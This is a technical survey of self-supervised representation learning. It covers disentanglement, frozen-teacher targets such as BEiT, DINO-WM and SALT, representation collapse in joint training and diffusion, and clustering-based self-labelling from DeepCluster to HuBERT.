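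In the rotated process, making the dog one unit larger without changing the brightness changes both factors by about 0.71. An encoder that outputs size and brightness separately is therefore perfectly disentangled if the original process made the data, and completely entangled if the rotated one did. We couldn't tell which process made the data by collecting more photographs. People find size and brightness the more natural pair because of their experience with dogs and lamps, not because of anything in the distribution of the images.

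The theorem covers any number $d>1$ of independent factors that have a density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions $f$ leave the distribution of the factors unchanged and yet satisfy

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere, meaning that every new factor depends on every old one. A plain rotation would not do for factors spread evenly over a square, since a rotated square is a different shape. But one can stretch each axis until its factor follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. If $T$ is the stretching and $R$ the rotation, then $f=T^{-1}\circ R\circ T$ has the required properties.

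*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help, but also that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real data. The clustering algorithm of Korchinski and colleagues used such structure to recover hidden symbols from unlabelled strings. It relied on the known length of each tuple and on the rule that every tuple has one parent. So learning abstract features from raw data is consistent with the theorem, provided that the method favours certain solutions and the structure of the data makes those solutions the right ones.

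Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random numbers and reconstruct it from them, using six methods and seven sets of simple images. Each method added a penalty meant to separate the factors. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point. Calculating the scores requires the true factors, so a researcher without labels could not tell a good run from a bad one. Settings that did best on one dataset and score matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9 per cent of the time on a different dataset and score.

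### Do later tasks need separated factors?

The theorem would matter less if separated factors were not useful. Locatello and colleagues tested the most commonly claimed benefit, that later tasks need fewer labelled examples. They divided each model's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. They warned against reading too much into the result because their models had not reliably produced disentangled representations.

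Van Steenkiste and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 with puzzles modelled on IQ tests, in which a network chooses the picture that completes a three-by-three grid. Networks learned faster and reached better final accuracy when given disentangled representations. Nai, Wen and colleagues repeated the puzzles with a wider range of encoders in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024). Half of their 720 encoders were variational autoencoders designed to separate factors, and the other half used BYOL, a general method that trains an encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of an image. They trained ten puzzle-solving networks on top of each encoder.

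On one of the two datasets, the best BYOL encoder reached 87.1 per cent accuracy with one type of puzzle-solver and 88.0 with the other, against 84.8 and 87.0 for the best autoencoders. Its disentanglement scores were only 0.13 and 0.12, against 0.60 and 0.68 for the autoencoders. Informativeness, measured by how accurately a linear probe could read the factors from the representation, predicted success better than disentanglement did. Disentangled autoencoders also tended to be informative, which could explain the earlier finding. When Nai and colleagues compared autoencoders that were about equally informative, disentanglement was weakly correlated with success after 1,000 training steps (between 0.09 and 0.28) and almost uncorrelated with it by the end of training.

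Nai and colleagues have the stronger case because they compared separation and informativeness directly and included encoders not designed to separate factors. However, they used only synthetic images. A person who wants to inspect or edit single factors may also still need them separated. For training later models, accessible information seems to matter more in a supplied representation than having one number per concept.

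### BEiT and its borrowed tokens

Most practical work takes the representation from a network trained earlier. BEiT fills in hidden image patches much as some language models fill in hidden words. This requires a vocabulary of patches, which Bao and colleagues took from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

DALL-E's tokenizer is the encoding half of a discrete autoencoder. It turns a photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes, and a decoder reconstructs the pixels from the codes. OpenAI trained the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. BEiT keeps the tokenizer fixed. It hides about 40 per cent of a photograph's patches, mostly in blocks, and the network assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 codes at every hidden position. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $z_i$ the correct code and $x^M$ the photograph with its gaps, the loss is

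$$L=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(z_i \mid x^M).$$

After 300 passes through ImageNet, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the network by continuing to train all its weights on labelled photographs. The version that had learned to predict tokens reached 82.9 per cent accuracy. A version that predicted pixels instead reached 81.0 per cent, slightly below the 81.8 per cent of a network trained on labels from the start. On a task that assigns a category to every pixel of a scene, the token version scored 44.7 and the pixel version 41.4. The pixel version was simple, and MAE later showed that a method designed around pixels does much better.

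Zhou and colleagues found mostly low-level detail in these tokens, whereas the categories that their own model, iBOT, learned included headlights and dogs' ears. The tokenizer's objective is a more likely cause than the amount of training data, because a code that helps to reconstruct pixels has to record colour and texture, whatever object they belong to. Bao and colleagues lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when they retrained the tokenizer on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs instead of DALL-E's 250 million, so the amount of data was probably not the cause.

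Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the choice of tokenizer matters by training the same small network for 300 passes with different targets for the hidden patches. One target came from DINO, a self-supervised model that learns by matching its outputs for two altered views of the same photograph. The last row of the table shows the result of adding DINO's whole-image objective to patch prediction.

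| Target for the hidden patches | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DALL-E tokens, as in BEiT | 23.5 | 81.4 |
| Outputs of a frozen DINO network | 60.0 | 81.7 |
| Outputs of the model's own moving-average teacher | 29.8 | 79.4 |
| The same, plus a whole-image objective (iBOT) | 74.2 | 81.5 |

A linear probe identified categories far more accurately after training with DINO targets than with DALL-E tokens, but the difference almost disappeared after fine-tuning. BEiT's tokens evidently provide a useful starting point for fine-tuning without making object categories explicit. The comparison with iBOT's full method is less even because its whole-image objective trains a single summary of the photograph, and Bao and colleagues point out that linear probing favours networks with such a summary. Among the three versions without the whole-image objective, the one that used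 the frozen DINO network as its target did best on both tests. But its linear-probe score was lower than that of DINO itself, which reached 72.5 per cent.

*BEiT v2* (2022) replaced the tokenizer with one trained by knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's features. The resulting codes are more abstract because the other network has already learned abstract features.

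### Planning with frozen features

In BEiT the supplied representation is only a target, and the new model learns its own. *DINO-WM* (2024) keeps the supplied representation throughout. It is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action, and it uses the features of DINOv2, a large successor to DINO, without changing them. If $h$ is the frozen encoder, $o_t$ the camera image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action, the core of its training is to lower

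$$\big\|\mathrm{Pred}(h(o_t),a_t)-h(o_{t+1})\big\|^2 .$$

Only the predictor can change. The encoder is fixed, so it cannot learn to represent all scenes alike, and a predictor that always returned the same vector would be wrong whenever the scene moved. Collapse is therefore impossible, and the loss needs no extra term to prevent it. To plan, a program encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to simulate sequences of actions, and picks one whose predicted outcome is close to the goal's representation. *DINO-WM* demonstrates this planning in six simulated environments, including a maze and a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The program can use the same model to plan for different goals from the same starting position, without training it for each goal.

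Ready-made features cannot adapt to the task. Suppose that two camera images differ only in whether a gripper is touching a thin cable, and that $h$ gives both the same representation. The predictor must then make the same forecast for both, however long it trains. $h$ may also record irrelevant details, such as a carpet's texture, which the predictor then has to predict. DINOv2's features are broad enough for simulated scenes with a few distinct objects, but this is little evidence that they would suffice for tasks that depend on details its training did not reward it for keeping. Other world models, such as LeWorldModel, learn the encoder and predictor together so that the features can adapt to the task.

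### SALT: a frozen teacher that its students surpass

The results so far suggest that a frozen target is only as good as the network that produces it. The strongest evidence against this comes from *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers trained video encoders with a method called SALT. They compared it with V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta in which a student predicts a teacher's representations of hidden regions, and the teacher is a moving average of the student.

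SALT has two stages. In the first, a teacher learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden blocks, which cover about 90 per cent of each clip. Li and colleagues then freeze the teacher, discard the pixel objective, and train a new student $f_\theta$ and predictor $g_\phi$ to lower

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g_\phi(f_\theta(x),\delta_y)-\bar f(y)\big\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ the hidden part, $\delta_y$ its position, and $\bar f$ the teacher. V-JEPA 2 uses the same formula, but its $\bar f$ changes as the student learns. SALT's teacher cannot collapse in the first stage because the pixels determine its target, and in the second stage the student's target stays fixed.

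A surprisingly poor teacher was good enough to train the students. Li and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a small classifier on top, and averaged the accuracy over four video and photo datasets. All the students in the table below had 300 million weights and learned from the same 3.6 million clips.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 67.4 | 76.5 |
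| 300 million weights | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| 1.8 billion weights | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| 300 million weights, trained only on photographs | 59.8 | 74.9 |
| 300 million weights, trained with a poorly suited mask | 49.5 | 73.7 |

The largest teacher was about 20 times the size of the smallest and scored 7.8 points higher, yet its student gained only 1.1 points. Teacher quality still matters at the bottom of the range, since the two weakest teachers gave SALT no advantage over V-JEPA 2, which scored 74.9 with the same total number of training steps. Training the teacher for longer was also a poor use of computing time. With 240,000 steps in total, training the teacher for 40,000 and the student for 200,000 produced a better student than splitting them 80,000 and 160,000.

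For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same clips for 240,000 steps, counting both of SALT's stages. With encoders of 300 million weights, SALT averaged 81.9 per cent over six tests and V-JEPA 2 averaged 79.6. With encoders of 600 million weights, SALT averaged 83.4 and V-JEPA 2 averaged 81.0, although SALT's teacher still had only 300 million weights.

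SALT also needed less computation, but the paper is inconsistent about how much less. It reports $1.2\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations for SALT's smaller model, including the teacher's training, and gives both $1.4\times10^{21}$ and $1.9\times10^{21}$ for the matching V-JEPA 2 model, so the reduction is between 14 and 37 per cent. SALT did better with less computation under either figure, since a SALT run half as long used $0.6\times10^{21}$ operations and still beat the full V-JEPA 2 run on the four-test average, 77.0 to 74.6.

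A more serious doubt concerns the V-JEPA 2 baseline, which Li and colleagues trained themselves. Its average score barely changed between 120,000 and 240,000 steps, so it may have been badly suited to the smaller dataset. On a test of recognising movements, SALT scored 74.9 per cent and the retrained V-JEPA 2 scored 68.2, but Meta's own V-JEPA 2 encoder of the same size, trained on 22 million videos, scored 73.7. SALT's lead over Meta's encoder is 1.2 points on this test and 0.3 on a test that depends more on appearance, though SALT used about a sixth as many videos. On tests of intuitive physics, which check whether a model's prediction error rises when a video shows something impossible, the retrained V-JEPA 2 was slightly ahead of SALT at all three sizes.

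The fixed target also makes the loss a better guide to whether training is going well. In one series of runs, a student's loss predicted its later accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.95. With a moving teacher, the loss may fall only because the target has become easier to predict.

Li and colleagues conclude that moving-average teachers may be unnecessary for learning high-quality representations. Their results support this for video encoders of up to about two billion weights, and refute the stronger claim that good latent prediction requires a teacher that improves during training. The researchers do not explain how students overtake their teachers. One plausible reason is that the student receives only part of the clip and so cannot predict the accidental details in the teacher's features. Training then favours what that part does determine, such as which objects are present and how they move.

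### How far a fixed target can take a model

SALT's teacher and BEiT's tokenizer both learned from pixels, while the tokenizer in *BEiT v2* learned from an earlier network's features. *DINO-WM* depends on DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images with a moving-average teacher, so the world model avoids collapse by using an encoder whose own training had to prevent it. The chain of training behind each of these encoders starts with an objective that used raw data, human labels, or a representation that was still being learned.

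SALT shows that the first encoder can be rather poor and trained with little compute. In the grammar of Korchinski and colleagues, even a rough target helps because it shortens the path to the hidden levels. Learning hidden level $\ell$ from visible tokens takes about $vm^{\ell+2}$ samples. If a frozen teacher already outputs the symbols of level $k$, the path is $k$ rules shorter, and the same level takes about $vm^{\ell-k+2}$ samples. In the ten-level example with five expansions per symbol, a teacher that has reached the third level reduces the number of samples from about 488 million to 3.9 million. But the target stays at the teacher's level, so each further level the student learns multiplies the number of samples needed by five, whereas that number stays constant for a model that predicts its own improving latents.

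Nobody has shown that a frozen target can supply the most abstract features in this sense. SALT's gains levelled off as the students grew, and the models with one billion and two billion weights were almost equal at recognising movements. Li and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, but the frozen target could also explain this. They tried replacing the teacher once, by freezing a partly trained student and using it to teach a new one. With the same total number of steps, this raised the four-test average from 78.2 to 78.6 in one schedule and from 77.9 to 78.5 in another.

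## How joint training collapses

A target can improve during training only if the encoder that produces it keeps learning alongside the predictor. If prediction error is the only loss, this joint training collapses. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

### A representation with one number

The smallest example uses a single number for each part of a photograph. Let $x$ be the brightness of the visible part and $y$ the brightness of the hidden part, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by a weight $p$. The loss is

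$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx-wy)^2\big]=w^2(p^2-2pr+1).$$

The predictor does best at $p=r$, where the loss is $w^2(1-r^2)$. The factor $1-r^2$ is the share of the variance of $y$ that $x$ leaves unexplained, and no predictor of this kind can reduce it. But the encoder can still lower the loss by shrinking $w$. With the predictor at its best value and a step size of $\eta$, each step of gradient descent gives

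$$w \leftarrow w-2\eta(1-r^2)\,w.$$

For $r=0.8$ and $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.928. After 100 steps, $w$ is about 0.0006 times its starting value and the loss is less than a millionth of what it was. But the predictions still explain 64 per cent of the target's variance, the same as at the start.

A different predictor would not prevent this. The bracket in the loss equals $(p-r)^2+1-r^2$, which is positive for every $p$ unless $x$ determines $y$ exactly, so the gradient always pushes $w$ towards zero. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved a version of this for linear networks with any number of inputs and outputs. The encoder's weights, written as one long vector, follow

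$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{vec}(W)=-H\,\mathrm{vec}(W),$$

where the matrix $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number throughout training, all the weights go to zero. With one input, one output and no extra penalty on large weights, $H$ is just $p^2-2pr+1$.

Shrinking can be undone by dividing by $w$, which recovers $x$ exactly, and a designer could also rescale every representation to the same length. But a deep network can collapse without shrinking, by pointing all its vectors in the same direction. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained an encoder on pairs of altered copies of ImageNet photographs, with a loss that depends only on the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. The network quickly reached the lowest possible loss, −1, but a linear probe then scored 0.1 per cent, which is chance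 for 1,000 categories.

Chen and He pointed out that a network whose training diverges can also score at chance, so they checked the vectors directly. After they rescaled each vector to length 1, each of its 2,048 numbers had a standard deviation of zero across photographs. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, each number would have a standard deviation of about 0.022. The same network with a stop-gradient on the target did not collapse, and its probe scored 67.7 per cent.

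### From two features to one

A representation with several features loses them at different speeds. Suppose the encoder has one weight for the colour of the lawn, which the visible part predicts well ($r=0.95$), and another for whether the dog's mouth is open, which it predicts poorly ($r=0.3$). If the features are independent and each has its own predictor, both weights follow the rule above. With a step size of 0.1, they change as follows:

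| Steps | Weight for colour | Weight for mouth | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

After 30 steps the loss has fallen by 97 per cent, and the representation has almost stopped recording the mouth.

This small model passes through all the forms of collapse that researchers distinguish. In complete collapse, every input gets the same vector, and both weights are heading toward this state. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ but fill only a few of the available directions, as they do here after 30 steps. In selective loss, particular features disappear because they are hard to predict. This is harder to notice because it can happen while the representation still varies in many directions.

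Effective rank, the last column of the table, measures dimensional collapse. To calculate it, one stacks the representations of many inputs into a matrix and finds its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions $p_i$, and

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

If the data extend equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is $k$. If they extend in only one direction, or if every input is mapped to the same nonzero vector, the effective rank is 1. The measure does not depend on overall size, so it would not detect a representation that shrank equally in every direction.

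Definitions of effective rank also vary. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the one above, while *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) replaces the singular values with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For centred data, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values and give lower effective ranks. The representation in the middle row of the table would score 1.13 instead of 1.50, so effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable.

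### Low loss and poor representations

When the target is learned, a model with a lower loss can even have worse representations. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared two predictors in a JEPA for tabular data, averaging over many settings. With the standard predictor, the final loss rounded to 0.000, the effective rank was 4.2 and a linear probe scored 28.2 per cent. With a predictor that started out nearly copying its input, the loss was 0.457, but the effective rank was 12.5 and the probe scored 43.3 per cent.

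*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant representation reaches the lowest possible loss with or without a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient changes the path that training takes but not the value of the loss at any point, so a low loss is not evidence of learning even in a model that uses one.

Effective rank is a better warning sign of collapse, but a high value does not guarantee a useful representation, since random noise also has a high effective rank. In a short ImageNet experiment by De Melo Costa and colleagues, two versions of I-JEPA had similar effective ranks, about 186 and 189, but their linear probes scored 29.2 and 31.7 per cent. Researchers therefore need a probe as well, although it can only test for features that someone has labelled.

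### Losing what is hard to predict

Prediction error alone rewards an encoder for dropping LeCun's pedestrian just as it does for dropping blades of grass. Let $z$ be the representation of the hidden part, $c$ the visible context and $g(c)$ the prediction. Dinh and Vo split the error into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g(c)-z\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big\|g(c)-\mathbb{E}[z\mid c]\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid c)\big].$$

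This decomposition has the same form as the one for pixels, where the data fixed the second term. Here $z$ comes from the encoder, so training can reduce that term too. In the one-number model, the term is $w^2(1-r^2)$. For example, the missing word in "The soup needs more ___" could be "salt" or "time". The variance is positive if the encoder gives the two words different vectors. Giving them the same vector removes their contribution to the variance, but it also removes the difference in meaning from the representation.

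Dinh and Vo tested this by training a text version of I-JEPA on 100,000 English sentences. They estimated the variance by filling each gap with 16 plausible completions and encoding the results. Midway through training, the variance on held-out sentences was 0.0116, about twice the value for an image model at the same step. It later fell to 0.0012, although the sentences were as ambiguous as before. Over the same period, the effective rank on held-out sentences dropped from roughly 4.7 to 1.6. In a separate run on 3 million sentences, the text model classified film reviews as positive or negative no more accurately than chance, while BERT, which predicts the missing words themselves, reached 81.9 per cent.

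The fall in variance is consistent with merging alternatives, but merging cannot be the whole explanation. The effective rank on the training sentences rose to more than 490, which suggests severe overfitting. The model also used a stop-gradient and a moving-average teacher, so it was not a pure case of joint training. Ambiguity does not make collapse inevitable, since data2vec also predicts latents from masked text and does not collapse.

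A model's representations can lose important information even when training prevents them from collapsing to a constant. Terver and colleagues trained a world model to navigate between two rooms, with penalties that kept its representations varied and an extra task of working out which action had led from one representation to the next. The model reached its goal in 97 per cent of trials with the extra task, but in only 1 per cent without it, even with the penalties still in place. A likely reason is that the position of the walls varied between trials but not within them. A representation that recorded only the walls would therefore be varied and perfectly predictable, but it would not show where the agent was.

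A similar failure appears in *CF-JEPA*, where Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slid along the edge of the camera image. LeWorldModel, which has a penalty against collapse, moved a simulated arm to a target in 86 per cent of trials when trained without the rectangles, but in only 7 per cent when trained with them. A decoder could no longer redraw the arm from the model's representations, and a measure of how many directions the representations filled fell from 48.2 to 2.2. The rectangles never covered the arm. Byrd and colleagues suspect the arm was too thin and took up too little of the image to give the model much to learn from.

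### Diffusion as Self-Distillation

Researchers have measured the collapse of joint training in image generators, and the equations suggest the cause. A latent diffusion model has an encoder that compresses a photograph into a latent $z$, a decoder that turns latents back into pixels, and a diffusion network that learns to turn random noise into new latents. Developers usually train the encoder and decoder first, then freeze them. In *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, Wang and Zhang (2025) tried to train all three as a single network.

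In each training example, a program mixes the latent with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion set by $t$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=tz+(1-t)\epsilon.$$

The network receives $z_t$ and predicts the difference $z-\epsilon$, called the velocity. Since $z-\epsilon=(z-z_t)/(1-t)$ and the network already has $z_t$ and $t$, predicting the velocity amounts to predicting the clean latent. If $f(z_t,t)$ is the estimate of $z$ implied by the network's output, and $w_t$ is a positive number that depends only on $t$, the loss is

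$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\Big(\big\|f(z_t,t)-\mathbb{E}[z\mid z_t]\big\|^2+\mathrm{Var}(z\mid z_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The diffusion network can reduce only the first term. The second is the uncertainty about the latent that remains given its noisy version. This term is constant when the encoder is frozen, but when the diffusion loss also trains the encoder, gradient descent can lower it by moving the latents closer together. If every photograph has the same latent $c$, the velocity is exactly $(c-z_t)/(1-t)$, which the network can calculate without learning anything about photographs.

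Wang and Zhang trained a small model on ImageNet in this way, and the effective rank of its latents quickly dropped to nearly 1. Their loss also included a term for how well the decoder reconstructed the photographs, which is impossible from a constant latent. That term stopped falling, so the diffusion loss evidently had a stronger effect on the latents. Other researchers have seen the same collapse in jointly trained generators. *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) reports that after 20 passes through the data, the collapsed model had a lower loss (0.00063) than the healthy one (0.00319).

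The first part of Wang and Zhang's remedy was a stop-gradient on the latent in the target, so that the encoder could no longer lower the loss by adjusting the target directly. The effective rank fell more slowly, but the latents still collapsed. Wang and Zhang attribute the collapse to the random noise in the velocity. They rely on an earlier finding that this kind of training is stable when the targets have a higher effective rank than the predictions, because fitting the predictions to the targets then raises the rank of both. The noise fills every direction, so a network that predicts the velocity has to produce outputs of high rank.

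They therefore made the network output the clean latent instead. Its best prediction is the average of the latents compatible with $z_t$, and averaging removes the noise. With both changes, the effective rank rose steadily and the reconstruction loss fell. Adding a moving-average teacher then made training smoother, and hiding 75 per cent of the encoder's input lowered the rank of the predictions further.

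These experiments show that the diffusion loss can destroy a latent space and that the two changes together prevented this early in the training of a small model. The explanation based on rank is less certain, and Wang and Zhang acknowledge that they know of no strict theory for why a predictor lowers the rank. They also did not test the two changes as a method of representation learning. The quality of their finished generator's images does not show how good a representation the changes would produce alone, because the generator also learned from image labels and from the features of DINOv3, a pretrained encoder.

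Any remedy for collapse in joint training has to stop rewarding the encoder for discarding information while leaving it free to learn features that nobody specified beforehand. In the one-number model, fixing $w$ at 1 would stop the collapse, but it would also fix the representation in advance, as a frozen encoder does. A stop-gradient instead makes gradient descent ignore the target's dependence on $w$, while a variance penalty raises the loss when $w$ is small.

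## Alternating between labelling data and learning from the labels

The oldest way to break the circular dependence is to alternate between labelling the data and learning from the labels. An algorithm groups the data by the model's current features and treats the group numbers as labels. It trains better features on those labels, which stay fixed like a frozen teacher's targets, then uses the new features to regroup the data. The labels can become more abstract with each round.

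K-means, a standard clustering method, takes turns in a similar way on data that never change. It gives each of $k$ groups a centre and repeats two steps. It puts every point in the group with the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its group. Suppose a network has turned three photographs of dogs into the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and three of buses into 9, 10 and 11. The starting centres, 1 and 2, are both among the dogs:

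| Step | Groups | Centres | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, assign points | {1}, {2, 3, 9, 10, 11} | 1 and 2 | 195 |
| Round 1, move centres | the same | 1 and 7 | 70 |
| Round 2, assign points | {1, 2, 3}, {9, 10, 11} | 1 and 7 | 34 |
| Round 2, move centres | the same | 2 and 10 | 4 |

The first grouping was poor, but it moved one centre far enough to make the second grouping correct. Neither step can raise the error, and a third round would change nothing here.

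Expectation-maximization extends this to partial membership, so a photograph can belong 70 per cent to one group and 30 per cent to another. For a statistical model with parameters $\theta$, the expectation step computes each point's memberships, $q_i(k)=p(k\mid x_i,\theta)$. The maximization step keeps these memberships fixed and chooses the $\theta$ that maximizes $\sum_i\sum_k q_i(k)\log p(x_i,k\mid\theta)$. Repeating the two steps never makes the data less probable under the model.

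*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) uses the term "E-step" for the way one deep-learning method assigns labels. But expectation-maximization works on fixed data. A network that learns its features can also move the points, and it can reduce the k-means error to zero by moving them all to the same place.

### DeepCluster

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* introduced DeepCluster, which alternates between k-means and training a network on ImageNet. It can start from random weights because untrained features, though poor, already allow 12 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 0.1 by chance. Each pass through the data has three steps:

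1. The network $f_\theta$ computes a feature vector for every photograph.
2. K-means divides the vectors into $k$ groups by choosing centres $c$ and group numbers $y_n$ that minimise $\frac1N\sum_n\|f_\theta(x_n)-c_{y_n}\|^2$.
3. The network trains as an ordinary classifier, predicting each photograph's group number from randomly cropped and flipped copies.

The third step can improve on the labels it starts with. A crop of a dog's head has the same label as the whole dog, so the network does better if it finds features they share. The next round of k-means then groups photographs by those features. Over 500 passes, which took 12 days on one graphics processor, the groups matched ImageNet's categories increasingly closely, although the training never used those categories.

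Putting every photograph in one group would satisfy both halves of the procedure, and DeepCluster avoids this in two ways. When a group becomes empty, the program picks another group, adds a slightly shifted copy of its centre, and divides its members between the two centres. It also samples photographs so that every group appears equally often in training, since otherwise a network could do well by always predicting the largest group.

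*Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* gives a further reason why DeepCluster does not collapse. The features are fixed while k-means runs, so k-means cannot pull them together, and its centres spread out to cover them. Training the classifier then pushes the clusters apart. But the two steps lower different losses, so it is hard to prove that the alternation converges.

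### Equal groups

The self-labelling method, SeLa, uses one loss for both steps. Let $p(y\mid x_i)$ be the probability the network gives to label $y$ for photograph $i$, and let $q(y\mid x_i)$ be 1 for the assigned label and 0 for the others. With $N$ photographs and $K$ groups, the problem is

$$\min_{p,q}\ -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y=1}^{K} q(y\mid x_i)\log p(y\mid x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}q(y\mid x_i)=\frac NK\ \text{ for every } y.$$

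The condition on the right is the equal-partition constraint. It rules out putting every photograph in one group, which would have $N$ members when only $N/K$ are allowed. It also raises the loss of a constant representation, which gives every photograph the same probabilities. Since each label applies to a fraction $1/K$ of the photographs, that loss is at least $\log K$. With 3,000 groups this is about 8, whereas without the constraint the loss could be zero.

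Suppose there are two groups and four photographs, and the network predicts that the photographs belong to group A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A is the more likely group for all four, but it can hold only two. The assignment that best fits the predictions moves the last two to B, because the network is least certain about them. For millions of photographs, SeLa uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which starts from a table of predicted probabilities with a row for each group and a column for each photograph. It rescales the rows so that all groups have the same total, then rescales the columns so that each photograph's values add up to one, and repeats. This takes about two minutes for ImageNet.

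Random groups of equal size also satisfy the constraint, so it does not make the groups meaningful. SeLa starts from such random labels. When these labels were never updated, a linear probe on the fourth layer of AlexNet, a small image network, scored 18.3 per cent, compared with 44.7 after 80 rounds of relabelling. Using ten groupings at once raised the score to 46.7, perhaps because photographs can be grouped by colour, viewpoint or type of object. Under a common test of the same layer, SeLa with ten groupings scored 47.1 per cent, DeepCluster 39.6, and a network trained on human labels 52.9.

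The finished labels are also useful without the network that produced them. A new AlexNet trained on them from scratch reached 46.5 per cent, almost matching the original's 46.7. Evidently, the labels and features had to develop together gradually to produce the final labels, but a new network can learn from those labels directly.

### Assigning groups batch by batch

DeepCluster and SeLa need repeated passes through the whole dataset, which is impractical with billions of images. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, removed this requirement with a method called SwAV. It keeps a set of learned group centres and assigns only the photographs in the current batch. The network receives two altered copies of each photograph, with features $z_t$ and $z_s$, and has to predict each copy's assignment from the other copy:

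$$L=\ell(z_t,q_s)+\ell(z_s,q_t),\qquad \ell(z_t,q_s)=-\sum_k q_s^{(k)}\log p_t^{(k)}.$$

Here $q_s$ is the assignment of copy $s$, and $p_t$ is the prediction from copy $t$, which depends on how well $z_t$ matches each centre. For a batch of $B$ photographs, the table of assignments $Q$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}Q_{ki}=\frac1K\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_{ki}=\frac1B.$$

SwAV allows a photograph to belong partly to several groups, which makes collapse possible again. If every photograph belongs equally to every group, both conditions hold, but the assignments carry no information. Caron and colleagues observed this collapse when they smoothed the assignments too strongly, so they kept the assignments close to all-or-nothing. The constraint therefore prevents collapse only when the assignments are fairly definite. A small batch also cannot fill thousands of groups evenly, so for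 batches of 256, Caron and colleagues added stored features from the previous 15 batches.

On ImageNet, a linear probe scored 75.3 per cent with SwAV and 76.5 per cent with a network of the same design trained on human labels. The newer training recipe, which included stronger alterations and more crops of each photograph, mattered more than the labelling method. It raised SeLa from 61.5 to 71.8 per cent, and DeepCluster scored 75.2 per cent after Caron and colleagues retrained it with the same recipe. SwAV's main advantage was therefore that it could learn from a single pass.

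### HuBERT's labels, round by round

The clearest measurements of labels improving come from speech research. A recording doesn't mark where one sound ends and the next begins, and it has no list of what the sounds are, so *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) had to create both the units and their labels. It started with 960 hours of audiobooks and described each short frame of sound by 39 numbers, called MFCC features, which summarise the frame's frequencies and how they change. K-means clustering sorted the frames into 100 groups. A network then learned to predict the group numbers of hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound.

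For the second round, Hsu and colleagues discarded these labels and ran k-means on the output of the trained network's sixth layer, this time with 500 groups. They trained a new network on the resulting labels. They then used the new network's ninth layer to produce labels for two larger models, which they trained on 60,000 hours of speech.

To measure label quality, they compared the labels with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, which a speech recogniser had aligned with the recordings. If $y$ is a frame's phoneme, $z$ its label and $H$ the entropy, or uncertainty, the score is

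$$\text{PNMI}=1-\frac{H(y\mid z)}{H(y)}.$$

It is 0 if the labels carry no information about the phonemes and 1 if they determine them completely. Hsu and colleagues also trained a new network for 100,000 steps on each set of labels, fine-tuned it on ten hours of transcribed speech, and measured its word error rate. All the labels in this comparison used 500 groups:

| Source of the labels | PNMI | Word error after predicting hidden frames | Word error after predicting visible frames |
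|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC features | 0.276 | 18.40 | 97.66 |
| First network, sixth layer | 0.637 | 11.91 | 23.29 |
| Second network, ninth layer | 0.704 | 10.75 | 13.79 |

The first relabelling produced most of the improvement. The second added much less but brought the word error rate close to the 10.38 per cent that Hsu and colleagues got with labels from a recogniser trained on transcripts.

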